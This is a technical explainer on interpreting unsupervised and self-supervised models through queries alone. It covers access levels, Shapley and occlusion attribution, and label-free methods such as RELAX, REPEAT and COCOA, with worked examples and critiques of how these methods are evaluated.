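# Interpreting Unsupervised Learning Models from Their Inputs and Outputs

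## How models learn without target outputs, and what a black box is

Unsupervised learning is machine learning in which an algorithm fits a model to data without a given target output for each input. In supervised learning, people label the training examples, for instance by marking which scans show a tumour, and training pushes the model's outputs towards those labels. An unsupervised algorithm gets only the scans. Its objective is usually to minimise a quantity that it can compute from the data. Broadly defined, unsupervised learning also includes self-supervised learning, where the target is part of the data. For example, the training procedure may hide the next word of a text and compare the model's guess with the actual word.

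Many people who rely on such models cannot look inside them. For example, a company may rent a language model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another, or a factory may buy a fault detector whose design the vendor keeps secret. These users can send inputs and read the outputs. How much they can learn this way depends on what the model outputs, which is determined by its objective.

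### Five kinds of model and what they return

K-means clustering sorts data points into $K$ groups. Bertrand, Mephu Nguifo and colleagues (2025), in *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN repeatability study*, write its objective as

$$\min_{p,c}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}\,\lVert x_i-c_k\rVert^2$$

where $c_k$ is the centre of cluster $k$, and $p_{ik}$ is 1 if point $x_i$ belongs to that cluster and 0 if it does not. Each point belongs to exactly one cluster, so the sum is the total squared distance from the points to their own centres. The usual algorithm picks $K$ starting centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing moves. Take the points 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line, with starting centres at 1 and 2. In the first pass the points 2, 9 and 10 all go to the second centre, which moves to 7. In the second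 pass the point 2 is closer to the first centre and changes sides, the centres move to 1.5 and 9.5, and the algorithm stops.

The procedure does not always find the best solution. It stops at a local minimum, a solution that no single step improves, so practitioners run it from several starting positions and keep the best result. Results can differ even from the same starting position. Bertrand and colleagues found that k-means in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, gave inconsistent results when it ran on more than two processor threads.

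The user has to supply the number of clusters, $K$. According to scikit-learn's *Clustering* documentation, the user gets back an array of integers, one per data point. The integers are arbitrary, so two runs can find identical groups but number them differently. In its experiments, *Fuzzy entropic triple k-means* (2026) therefore permutes the estimated clusters to match the true ones as closely as possible before comparing them.

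Density and distance models return an anomaly score, a number for how unusual an input is. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) formulates the task as finding the regions where normal data are sparse. A density model does this by choosing the probability density $p$ that makes the training data most likely. Its natural score for an input $x$ is $-\log p(x)$, so rarer inputs score higher. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) calls this negative log-likelihood the standard choice. One common distance model, described in *Outlier detection in mixed-attribute data* (2025), ranks objects by how far they are from their nearest neighbours. It stores the training data and measures distances, without estimating a density or minimising anything. Both kinds of score only rank inputs, so someone must then choose the threshold above which an input counts as anomalous.

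An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder $e$ turns an input into a vector, usually a much shorter one, and the decoder $d$ tries to rebuild the input from that vector. Training minimises the reconstruction error,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-d(e(x_i))\rVert^2 .$$

The vector $e(x)$ is the representation, or embedding. Because it is smaller than the input, the encoder cannot copy the input in full and must keep what helps most in rebuilding it. Principal component analysis, a much older technique, does the same using only linear projections. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) groups both methods as reconstruction models, which flag inputs that they rebuild badly. When developers want the representation itself, they typically keep the encoder and discard the decoder, as Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) note in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*.

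Contrastive encoders also return a vector, but nothing has to be rebuilt from it. Training places related inputs close together and unrelated ones further apart. In SimCLR, a well-known method for images, two inputs are related if they are altered copies of one picture, for example two different crops. Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues (2025), in *I-Con*, give the general form. For an encoder $f$, the probability that the model assigns to $x_j$ being the partner of $x_i$ is

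$$q(j\mid i)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x_i)\cdot f(x_j)\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\big(f(x_i)\cdot f(x_k)\big)}$$

and training minimises $-\log q(j\mid i)$ over the true pairs. The dot product in the numerator is large when two vectors point the same way. CLIP, which embeds both pictures and text, applies the same recipe to pairs made of an image and its caption.

Alshammari and colleagues prove that over 23 methods, including k-means, SimCLR and CLIP, minimise the same quantity: the average mismatch between two distributions over "neighbours". The designer typically fixes one distribution and the model learns the other. This matters for interpretation because human choices shape what a model learns even when it has no target outputs. Nobody tells a SimCLR encoder what to output for a given photograph, but somebody decided that a photograph and its recoloured copy belong together, and an encoder that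 ignores colour will do well under that decision.

Next-token predictors are the models behind today's chat systems. A token is a word or a piece of one. Given a text $x_1,\dots,x_T$, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta\ -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; at 0.01 it adds 4.6. The output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Inside, the model first computes a score for each token $v$, the logit $z_v$, and then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Taking logarithms of the result gives

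$$\log p_v = z_v-\log\sum_u \exp(z_u).$$

The subtracted term is the same for every token, so anyone who can read the log-probabilities knows the logits up to one constant.

Whether this still counts as unsupervised is partly a matter of convention. Alshammari and colleagues classify masked language modelling, a related method in which the model fills in hidden tokens, as supervised learning, with the hidden token as the label. But no person wrote those labels, which is the difference that matters when interpreting the result.

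### What the missing target takes away

Most obviously, the outputs of a model trained without target outputs have no names. If a classifier returns 0.9 in its second position, that is the score for "tumour", because the developer assigned that position to tumours. Cluster 3 has no such name, and neither do the axes of an embedding.

There is also no correct answer to compare the output with, so an unsupervised model has no error rate like a supervised model's. A clustering objective measures how tight the clusters are, but it falls as $K$ rises and reaches zero when every point has its own cluster. A low value therefore doesn't show that the groups are real. Next-token predictors are a partial exception because the text contains the next token, but a low probability for that token may only mean that several other continuations were just as good.

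Labels also show what a model is for. An encoder trained without labels to remove noise from images may become the first stage of a diagnostic system or a search engine, though its training objective refers to neither. Whether it works depends on a use that somebody chose after training.

An analyst can ask why the classifier returned "tumour", but to explain an unsupervised model's output, the analyst must first choose which number computed from that output to explain. Different choices can lead to different explanations of the same output.

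### Queries, and access beyond them

Black-box analysis means studying a model only by choosing inputs and observing outputs, without access to its weights (the numbers set by training), gradients or internal activations. A query is one input together with the output the model returns for it. Queries vary a good deal in how informative they are.

The least informative black boxes return only a label. A k-means model, for example, usually gives the same label when a point moves slightly, so the analyst learns something new only when the point crosses a cluster boundary. A score, such as an anomaly detector's, is much more informative because small changes to the input usually change the score slightly. An encoder returns a vector, so each query often yields hundreds of measurements, though the quantities measured have no names.

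Log-probabilities from a language model are even more informative, when they are available. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) reports that some commercial APIs return them for the few most likely tokens and others return none. Without them, one can sample many answers and count how often each appears. Estimating a probability of 1 in 100 this way, with a standard error of a tenth of its value, takes about 10,000 samples, whereas a single log-probability would be enough.

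The literature does not agree on what counts as black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from grey-box access, which gives limited internal information, and white-box access, which gives full access. The paper classes sampling probabilities as grey-box. So does *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which lists log-probabilities and logits alongside inner neuron activations. This is reasonable for a chat product whose output is text. But a next-token predictor outputs probabilities, so an analysis that reads only those is still an analysis of inputs and outputs. It matters more that a study states exactly what its queries returned than which label it uses.

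Analysts may have access to more than queries. Gradients give the rate at which an output changes when an input number or a weight changes slightly, and software computes them by working backwards through the model. Weights and activations allow direct study of the mechanism. Sources classify access to training data differently. Casper and colleagues put it under "outside-the-box" access, together with documentation and source code, while *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (2024) includes it in white-box access. Idé and Abe use "doubly black-box" for the case where the analyst has neither the internals nor the training data, as is usual for a paying customer.

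Many papers call a model a "black box" even though they use its gradients. Crabbé and van der Schaar write of "unsupervised black-box models" throughout, yet several of their methods require gradients, some with respect to the model's own parameters. *Gradient-free Post-hoc Explainability Using Distillation Aided Learnable Approach* (2024) has a category for methods with "gradient access to black-box". Idé and Abe explain that people often regard a deep network as a black box even when they can read every parameter, because there are so many. In that usage the phrase means "too complicated to follow", but for an outside analyst it means that the model's internals are inaccessible, so a method that suits the first situation may be useless in the second.

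The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because queries can be used to estimate gradients. An analyst can change one input number by a tiny amount, query the model again, and divide the change in output by the change in input to estimate the gradient for that number. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) builds an explanation method on gradient estimation of this general kind, with no internal access. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so changing them one at a time takes 150,529 queries to estimate the gradient at a single image. This procedure fails if the model returns only labels.

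An analyst should also find out which version of a model they are querying. Most deployed chat models are first trained to predict the next token (pretraining) and then trained further with feedback, in which people or other models rate answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the better-rated ones. The second stage changes the model's output probabilities, so a finding about the pretrained model may not hold for the chat model, or vice versa. Charnock and colleagues list checkpoints from different points in training, and versions without harmlessness training, among the things a developer could make available to outside evaluators. An ordinary account usually gives access to only one version, and filters may act on its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues point out that evaluators with black-box access cannot study those filters separately from the model.

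### Feature attribution

Feature attribution is the most common way to explain a single output. It scores each part of the input (such as a pixel, a word, or a column in a table) by how much that part contributed to one chosen number, called the explanation target. For an anomaly detector, the target can be the anomaly score. For a next-token predictor, it can be the log-probability of one token. An embedding has no single number to use as the target, so the analyst has to construct one.

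Occlusion, the simplest method, replaces one feature with a neutral value, queries the model again, and records how far the target falls. For example, a detector might give a card payment with two features, amount and country, an anomaly score of 10. With typical values for both, the score is 2. With the real amount and a typical country it is 5, and with the real country and a typical amount it is 3. Occlusion credits the amount with $10-3=7$ and the country with $10-5=5$. These add up to 12, although the score rose by only 8, because occlusion counts twice the 4 points that come from the two features in combination. Redundant features cause the opposite error. If either feature alone were enough to bring the score to 10, removing one would change nothing, and both would get zero.

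The Shapley value, which comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley's work on dividing the gains of cooperation, deals with both problems by averaging. Start with all $n$ features at their neutral values, switch them to their actual values one at a time, and note how much the target changes when feature $i$ has its turn. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

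Here $N$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the target when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the rest are neutral. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The card payment's two features have only two possible orders. If the amount comes first, it adds $5-2=3$ and the country then adds $10-5=5$. If the country comes first, it adds $3-2=1$ and the amount then adds $10-3=7$. On average, the amount adds $(3+7)/2=5$ and the country adds $(5+1)/2=3$.

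With 20 features there are already 1,048,576 subsets to query, so in practice software such as KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values from a sample of them. LIME instead perturbs the input at random, queries the model on the results, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, using its coefficients as the scores. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that both methods need only query access to the model. The user must still decide what "neutral" means. The usual version of the Shapley value averages over the data distribution, and Idé and Abe observe that this requires training data, which an outsider does not have. The outsider has to substitute a sample of their own inputs, and the scores then depend on that sample.

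Integrated gradients follows a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input and multiplies each feature's total change by the target's average gradient along that line. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) classifies it as a white-box method because it relies on gradients.

The Shapley values in the example add up to 8, exactly the rise from 2 to 10. This property is called completeness: for a target $g$, the scores $a_i$ sum to the output minus a baseline $a_0$,

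$$\sum_{i} a_i = g(x)-a_0 .$$

Crabbé and van der Schaar consider completeness arguably one of the most important properties that attribution methods share. They give the baseline as zero for LIME, the model's average output for SHAP (the family that includes KernelSHAP), and the output at the baseline input for integrated gradients. Completeness fixes only the total of the scores, so scores of 8 for the amount and 0 for the country would satisfy it just as well. If the data fall into several distinct groups, there may be no sensible "typical" input to start from, which Idé and Abe regard as a major limit on using integrated gradients for anomalies.

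Researchers disagree about whether attributions from queries are worse than attributions from gradients. Casper and colleagues think techniques that only modify inputs are frequently misleading and can fail to identify causal relationships between features and outputs. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* argues that the opposite is more likely, citing experiments by Adebayo and others in which some gradient-based maps hardly depended on the model's weights and resembled the output of an edge detector. Much of this dispute seems to be about what an attribution should be faithful to. Occlusion records how the output changed when the input changed, and that record is correct for the inputs tested. It is a far weaker account of the mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

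## Explaining which parts of an input shape its representation

Feature attribution explains a single number, but an encoder returns a vector whose entries have no names, so an analyst has to choose a number to explain. Simply picking one of the entries fails, as a small example shows.

Suppose an encoder returns its two input features unchanged, $f(x)=x$. The input is $x=(1,1)$, and the neutral value of each feature is 0. The first coordinate of the output equals feature 1, so its Shapley values are 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. Rotating every output by 45 degrees changes the first coordinate to $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$ and its Shapley values to 0.71 and -0.71. Feature 2 had no influence on this coordinate before the rotation, but now has as much influence as feature 1, with the opposite sign.

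Rotating every representation in the same way preserves their lengths, distances and angles, so a nearest-neighbour search returns the same results and a linear classifier can do equally well. Training may not determine the rotation, because the contrastive objective depends on the outputs only through their dot products, which rotation preserves. An explanation of "coordinate 1" therefore depends partly on which rotation training happened to produce.

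### A target that survives rotation

Crabbé and van der Schaar avoid the axes by comparing the representation with itself. They hold the input $x$ fixed, let $\tilde x$ stand for any altered version of it, and take as the explanation target the inner product

$$g_x(\tilde x)=\langle f(x),f(\tilde x)\rangle .$$

In the example this is $\tilde x_1+\tilde x_2$, so each feature gets 1. After the rotation, $f(x)$ is $(0,\sqrt2)$ and the second coordinate of the altered input's representation is $(\tilde x_1+\tilde x_2)/\sqrt2$. The product of the two second coordinates is again $\tilde x_1+\tilde x_2$, so the attributions are still 1 and 1.

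The formula comes from the idea of computing attributions for each output entry separately and adding them up, weighting each entry by its value at $x$ so that inactive entries contribute nothing. Many attribution methods are linear, meaning that the attributions of a sum of functions are the sums of their attributions. For these methods, the weighted total equals the attribution of the weighted sum of the entries, which is the inner product. The SimCLR encoder that Crabbé and van der Schaar tested therefore needs one attribution run instead of 512.

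Completeness carries over as well. At the original input the target equals the squared length of the representation, so for any linear and complete method the label-free scores $b_i$ satisfy

$$\sum_i b_i=\lVert f(x)\rVert^2-b_0,$$

where $b_0$ is the method's baseline value. In the example the baseline is 0 and the scores sum to 2, the squared length of $(1,1)$.

This protection covers rotations, reflections and swaps of axes, but not stretching. If the encoder returned $(10x_1,x_2)$ instead, the scores would be 100 and 1, even though a linear classifier trained on the output could undo the stretch. The target therefore assumes that lengths and angles in the representation space are meaningful. This assumption is reasonable for a contrastive encoder, whose training defines similarity by dot products, but harder to justify for an autoencoder, because the decoder can undo a stretch without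 changing the reconstruction.

Crabbé and van der Schaar used the scores to compare encoders trained on the same handwritten digits for different tasks: reconstructing the image, removing noise, filling in missing pixels, and classifying the digit with labels. The correlations between the encoders' attribution maps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44. Switching from one unsupervised task to another changed the maps about as much as switching to classification did.

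### Masking the input and measuring the angle

Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, use the cosine similarity between the original representation $h$ and the representation $\bar h$ of a masked copy:

$$s(h,\bar h)=\frac{\langle h,\bar h\rangle}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert\bar h\rVert}.$$

The cosine does not depend on the lengths of the two vectors. If hiding part of a picture only shortens the representation, the inner product falls but the cosine stays at 1. Wickstrøm and colleagues prefer the cosine partly because many self-supervised encoders are trained with it.

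To explain an image, RELAX draws a random grid of 7 by 7 cells, each either kept or blanked. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image with smooth transitions, crops it at a random position, multiplies the image by it and queries the encoder. After $N$ masks, the score of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$\bar R_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}s(h,\bar h_n)\,M_{ij}(n),$$

where $M_{ij}(n)$ is 1 if mask $n$ keeps the pixel, 0 if it blanks it, and in between at the edges. Pixels score highly if the representation stays close to the original whenever they are visible.

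RELAX scores rank the parts of a picture, but a positive score does not show that a part had any influence, and the scores do not add up to a meaningful total. For example, if only the left half of a picture matters, the similarity might be 1 when that half is visible and 0.2 when it is not. With four equally likely masks (both halves, left only, right only, neither), the left half scores $(1+1)/4=0.5$. The right half scores $(1+0.2)/4=0.3$, although it has no effect on the similarity.

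Wickstrøm and colleagues checked how often the highest-scoring pixel lay on an object that people had marked in the photograph. With a SimCLR encoder and the PASCAL VOC photographs, it did so 68.7% of the time for RELAX and 60.1% for the best of three gradient methods. The comparison was not quite fair to the gradient methods, because they averaged over all the output entries, which made their maps depend on the arbitrary axes. In the two-feature example, averaging the coordinates gives each feature a score of 0.5 before the rotation, but gives them 0.71 and 0 after it.

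*REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same group, gave the gradient methods the inner-product target instead. With a ResNet-50 encoder, guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, then tied with RELAX at 0.86 in a similar test of location on the VOC photographs. With a vision transformer encoder, it scored 0.47 and RELAX scored 0.85. Both encoders were trained on labelled images, so the comparison is more informative about the attribution methods than about unsupervised training.

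The RELAX study also showed 13 people six maps for each of ten pictures and asked them to choose the one closest to how they would explain the picture's important content. RELAX received 79 of the 130 votes, and a version of it that removes uncertain scores received 29. The three gradient methods together received 21, and a map of random noise received 1. These votes measure agreement with people, and an encoder may depend on something that people would ignore.

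The study gives an example of this with HOG, an older, hand-designed procedure that describes a picture by the directions of its edges. For a photograph of a cat on a staircase, the RELAX map for HOG put much of its weight on a cord running along the stairs. This is plausible, since a long sharp line produces strong edges. A test that scores maps by how well they highlight the cat would still give this map a lower score.

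### Which methods need only queries, and how many

All of these targets need only the encoder's output vectors, so whether an outsider can use them depends on the attribution method. The four methods in Crabbé and van der Schaar's experiments all need gradients or other internals: saliency (the plain gradient), integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and DeepLift. But their target also works with KernelSHAP, which only needs to query the encoder. Wickstrøm and colleagues tested that combination in the REPEAT study, where it located objects poorly, scoring 0.29 on the VOC photographs with the ResNet-50 encoder.

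RELAX also needs only queries. It adapts RISE, a random-masking method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image classifiers, but records a similarity for each mask instead of a class probability.

The price is the number of queries. RELAX used 3,000 masks per image, so explaining a thousand images takes three million queries. Wickstrøm and colleagues derive how many masks are enough: to keep the error of a pixel's score below $t$ with probability $1-\delta$, one needs

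$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

The paper states that 3,000 masks keep the error below 0.01 with 99% probability. Its own formula requires about 26,500 masks for that, and 3,000 masks guarantee only an error below about 0.03. The scores are probably more accurate than this in practice, since the measured errors were much smaller than the bound. The guarantee also applies to each pixel separately, not to all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image at once.

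Attribution takes far less computation with access to the model's gradients. Integrated gradients typically takes about 50 steps per image, each a forward and a backward pass through the network. Estimating the same gradients from queries, one input number at a time, would take about 7.5 million queries. Random masks need fewer queries because they give up detail. On a 7 by 7 grid, each cell is 32 pixels wide, so the map shows which region matters but little of the fine structure inside it.

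The cosine similarity between the representations of an altered input and the original reaches its maximum of 1 when the two inputs are equal. The gradient is zero at that point, so a plain gradient map is blank. Methods that average over a path of altered inputs avoid this problem, as do random masks, which don't use gradients.

### How certain a score is

RELAX also returns an uncertainty for each pixel, computed from the same queries:

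$$\bar U_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(s(h,\bar h_n)-\bar R_{ij}\big)^2M_{ij}(n).$$

A pixel's uncertainty is high when the similarity varies a lot among the masks that keep the pixel. Wickstrøm and colleagues tried setting the scores of the more uncertain pixels to zero. This improved faithfulness, by their measure, for two encoders and reduced it for a third.

The REPEAT study argues that this is the wrong quantity. Suppose that any score above 2 counts as important, and two pixels score $5.6\pm0.1$ and $5.6\pm1.2$. RELAX would report the second as much less certain, but both are clearly important. REPEAT therefore runs RELAX ten times with fresh masks and marks a pixel as important in a given run if its score is at least the average for that map. If $I_{ij}(k)$ is 1 for an important pixel in run $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $A(k)$ is the highest score in that run, the final importance and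 uncertainty are

$$\bar p_{ij}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}I_{ij}(k)\,\frac{\bar R_{ij}(k)}{A(k)},\qquad \bar U_{ij}=\bar p_{ij}(1-\bar p_{ij}).$$

With about 1,000 masks per run, this costs about 10,000 queries per image.

The formula only partly matches the argument for it. If a pixel passes the threshold in all ten runs, each time with half the maximum score, its classification never changes, yet $\bar p_{ij}$ is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 0.25, the largest possible value. Wickstrøm and colleagues added the weighting by score so that important pixels could be ranked, but it makes the uncertainty depend on the size of the score again. The runs also differ only in their masks and would all agree with unlimited masks, so REPEAT partly measures whether more queries would change the map.

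Even so, REPEAT behaves more sensibly than its predecessor, RELAX, on unfamiliar data. Wickstrøm and colleagues tested whether each method's uncertainty could separate ordinary photographs from unfamiliar satellite images. They measured this by the AUROC, which is 1 if every unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than every familiar one, and 0 if the order is reversed. With the ResNet-50 encoder, REPEAT scored 1.000 and RELAX 0.000, so RELAX was consistently less uncertain about the satellite images than about the photographs. But REPEAT scored only 0.001 on small pictures of clothing that were enlarged to fit the vision transformer. Wickstrøm and colleagues suspect this is because REPEAT rates the pictures' large black backgrounds as unimportant with high confidence.

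The uncertainty can also reveal what the importance map misses. In a further experiment, half the images in a collection contained faint patterns added to spoil later training. Importance scores barely distinguished these images from clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.59, while the uncertainty reached 0.86. For a picture of a bird, the importance map highlighted the bird with or without the added pattern, and only the uncertainty map showed the pattern.

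### Similar to what, and compared with what

The targets so far compare an input with itself. They can show which pixels keep a representation where it is, but the place itself may mean nothing to the user. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, let the user choose the comparison. The user supplies a corpus $C$, such as 100 pictures of dogs, and a foil $F$ of $m$ contrasting pictures, such as a random sample. The explanation target of their method, COCOA, is the average similarity to the corpus minus the average similarity to the foil:

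$$\gamma(\tilde x)=\frac1{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}s\big(f(\tilde x),f(c)\big)-\frac1m\sum_{v\in F}s\big(f(\tilde x),f(v)\big).$$

In the two-feature example, let the corpus be the single input $(1,0)$ and the foil $(0,1)$. At $x=(1,1)$, the similarities to the corpus and the foil are both 0.71, so the target is 0. Removing feature 1 leaves $(0,1)$ and lowers the target to -1, while removing feature 2 leaves $(1,0)$ and raises it to 1. Occlusion therefore gives feature 1 a score of 1 and feature 2 a score of -1, whereas the inner-product target gave both a score of 1. Both results are correct, because both features help produce this representation but only the first makes it more like $(1,0)$ than like $(0,1)$.

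The target $\gamma$ is the dot product of the input's representation, scaled to length 1, with a single vector in the representation space. That vector is the average of the corpus representations minus the average of the foil representations, with each representation scaled to length 1 before averaging. An analyst queries the corpus and the foil once, stores the vector, and then needs only one query per masked image. Lin and colleagues used 5,000 masks with RISE. Their foil had 1,500 images, enough to keep the error in the average foil similarity below 0.05 with at least 99% probability.

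Choosing a corpus brings human categories back in after training. COCOA worked fairly well with a single corpus image, and results changed little beyond 20. With CLIP, which also embeds text, a caption can replace the corpus. Lin and colleagues used captions of the form "This is a photo of a P" and 20,000 masks per picture. In a photograph with a bicycle and a car, the maps highlighted whichever one the caption named. Lin and colleagues showed these maps as examples and did not score them. They also note that COCOA cannot explain similarity to a corpus about which the model has learned nothing.

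The corpus can also be another version of the same picture. Lin and colleagues used a photograph as the corpus and explained its flipped, cropped or recoloured copies, to see which features kept a SimCLR representation stable. For an English springer spaniel, the maps highlighted the face in every copy that a classifier still labelled correctly. When they rotated the picture by 90 degrees, the classifier labelled it a llama and the highlighted region moved to the body. *HiLRP* (2026) uses a related target, the cosine similarity between a picture and its mirror image, and attributes it to the pixels by passing a score backwards through a vision transformer. Because rescaling a vector does not change the cosine, these scores would sum to zero, so HiLRP treats the cosine's denominator as a constant. This procedure requires access to the model's internals, but someone without that access could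 measure the same similarity while masking parts of one picture and leaving its mirror image unchanged.

Attributing the similarity between two inputs to pairs of features, one from each input, is a separate problem. Tracing a representation to the training examples that shaped it is also a separate problem. *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (2025) does this with access to the model's internals and training data.

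### Testing an attribution

There is no correct map to compare an attribution against, so researchers usually test it by changing the pixels it ranks and measuring the effect on the output. A deletion test replaces the original picture's pixels in order of importance, highest first, while tracking some measure of the output. If the order is good, the measure falls quickly, and the area under its curve, which is its average value over the whole run, is small. An insertion test starts from a degraded picture and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

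Lin and colleagues replaced pixels with blurred ones and measured the probability that a linear classifier, trained on the representations, gave to the corpus class. The table shows their insertion scores for pictures in the corpus class. "Itself" means similarity to the picture's own representation.

| Attribution method | Explanation target | ImageNet, SimCLR | CIFAR-10, SimSiam | X-rays, ResNet-18 |
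|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Itself | 0.362 | 0.403 | 0.631 |
| Integrated gradients | COCOA | 0.422 | 0.386 | 0.807 |
| RISE (queries only) | Itself | 0.396 | 0.630 | 0.704 |
| RISE (queries only) | COCOA | 0.456 | 0.663 | 0.840 |
| Random order | None | 0.269 | 0.329 | 0.624 |

With integrated gradients, COCOA raised the score on ImageNet and much more on the X-rays, but lowered it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. That drop depended on the metric and the similarity measure. Deletion improved on the same images, from 0.249 to 0.230, and insertion rose from 0.343 to 0.379 when Lin and colleagues replaced the cosine with the inner product. With RISE, COCOA improved results on all three datasets.

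The large gain on the X-rays needs some qualification. The 0.631 that COCOA improved on is hardly better than a random order. It was also computed with the cosine, whereas Crabbé and van der Schaar define their target with the inner product, which raises the score to 0.696 and shrinks COCOA's lead from 0.176 to 0.110. The encoder was also supervised. Lin and colleagues trained it to tell normal from abnormal X-rays, so its representations already separated the two classes that the test measures. Labels can also shape an encoder more subtly. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi et al., 2026) studies encoders whose training pulls together all examples of the same class.

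Pictures outside the corpus class give better evidence that COCOA measures something different. For these, the test restores the pixels that should bring the encoder's representation of, say, a dog picture closer to those of cats. With RISE on CIFAR-10, COCOA scored 0.107 and a random order scored 0.070. Ranking pixels by their effect on the picture's similarity to itself scored 0.039, worse than random, presumably because it restores the most dog-like pixels first.

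The results do not show whether query-based or gradient-based methods give better maps. With the COCOA target, RISE had the highest insertion scores on all three datasets, but gradient methods had the best deletion scores on all three. RISE highlights broad regions, which may help more with insertion, where the test rebuilds a recognisable picture, than with deletion, where it removes parts of one.

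A more basic worry is that an attribution can end up being graded by its own target. Lin and colleagues also ran the tests with contrastive corpus similarity as the measure, and COCOA won throughout. They call this an important sanity check but "perhaps unsurprising", since the measure is exactly what COCOA explains. Crabbé and van der Schaar's main test has a milder form of the same problem. They masked the highest-scoring features and measured how far the representation moved, and it moved much further than when they masked random ones. But the squared distance it moves is

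$$\lVert f(x)-f(\tilde x)\rVert^2=\lVert f(x)\rVert^2+\lVert f(\tilde x)\rVert^2-2\,g_x(\tilde x),$$

and the last term contains their explanation target. Unless the length of the representation changes enough to compensate, any masking that lowers the target also increases the distance. So the test can show that a method explains its target competently, which is worth knowing, but it gives little reason to prefer that target to another.

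The classifier in Lin and colleagues' test is more independent, because it learned from labels that COCOA's formula does not use. But the explanation methods and the test filled in missing pixels with the same kind of blur, so any errors the blur causes affect both.

The label-free paper has received more scrutiny than is usual for work in this area. A reproduction study by Pariza et al. (2023) reused and extended the original code and covered four of the paper's claims. Langezaal, Belleman and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, examined what they considered its three main claims. Garcarz, Giorkatzi and colleagues (2023) published another study, *[Re] Reproducibility Study*, in the same journal. Reusing and extending the code is a good way to find fragile results, but repeating the masked-feature test cannot remove the test's overlap with the target.

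### Masked inputs unlike anything in training

Every method that hides part of an input has to put something in its place. Most training sets contain nothing like a photograph with black or blurred patches, so training doesn't guarantee how an encoder will represent one. If the similarity falls when a mask covers the dog, the cause may be the dog's absence or the patch itself, and queries alone can't distinguish the two because they return the same number in both cases.

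Results from the REPEAT study suggest that the masks themselves affect the representation. Wickstrøm and colleagues made 1,000 masked versions of each of 1,000 photographs and compared their representations with those of the originals. The similarities ranged from 0.5 to 0.84, so no mask left the representation close to the original, although some must have hidden mainly background. This is not conclusive, because each mask also removes a large part of the picture.

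In the RELAX study, Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that masking changes the distribution of pixel values, but report that this did not affect their explanations. They compared black masks with random noise that matched each pixel's average and spread in the data. For SimCLR on the VOC photographs, the highest-scoring pixel lay on an object 68.7% of the time with black masks and 66.6% with noise, and most of the other differences were smaller. This suggests that the choice between black and noise matters little, but it is weaker evidence that masking in general doesn't affect the explanations, because a photograph with patches of noise is also unnatural.

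The replacement value also affects which parts of an input can get credit. Crabbé and van der Schaar used black for handwritten digits, the average normal heartbeat for heart recordings, and a blurred copy for photographs. Black is a fairly natural choice for digits on a black background, because a digit still looks like a digit when some of its strokes turn black. But replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, and integrated gradients, which multiplies by the difference from the baseline, gives every such pixel a score of exactly zero. The gap on the left side of a 3 therefore gets no credit, even though it distinguishes the 3 from an 8. Trying a second replacement value will at least show which conclusions depend on the first.

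Adding a foil helps with part of the problem. Lin and colleagues point out that scoring features by a representation's similarity to itself can reward features that merely keep the representation away from noise. COCOA counts only movement along the direction between two sets of real examples, so movement in unrelated directions matters less. The foil does not make the masked images any more realistic.

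Crabbé and van der Schaar went further by removing the highest-scoring pixels from the digit images and training a new autoencoder on what was left. Its error rose more than when they removed random pixels. Because the new model was trained on masked digits, unfamiliarity with the masks cannot explain the difference. But the test requires the training data and a training run for every setting. It also describes the new model rather than the original, and the two may depend most on different pixels.

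### Axes that are supposed to have names

Another approach is to train an encoder whose output entries each have a meaning. Disentangled autoencoders attempt this with a training penalty, weighted by a parameter $\beta$, that is meant to make each entry respond to one underlying property of the data, such as the position or size of a shape. If that works, one could explain each entry separately, and its map should show which property it represents.

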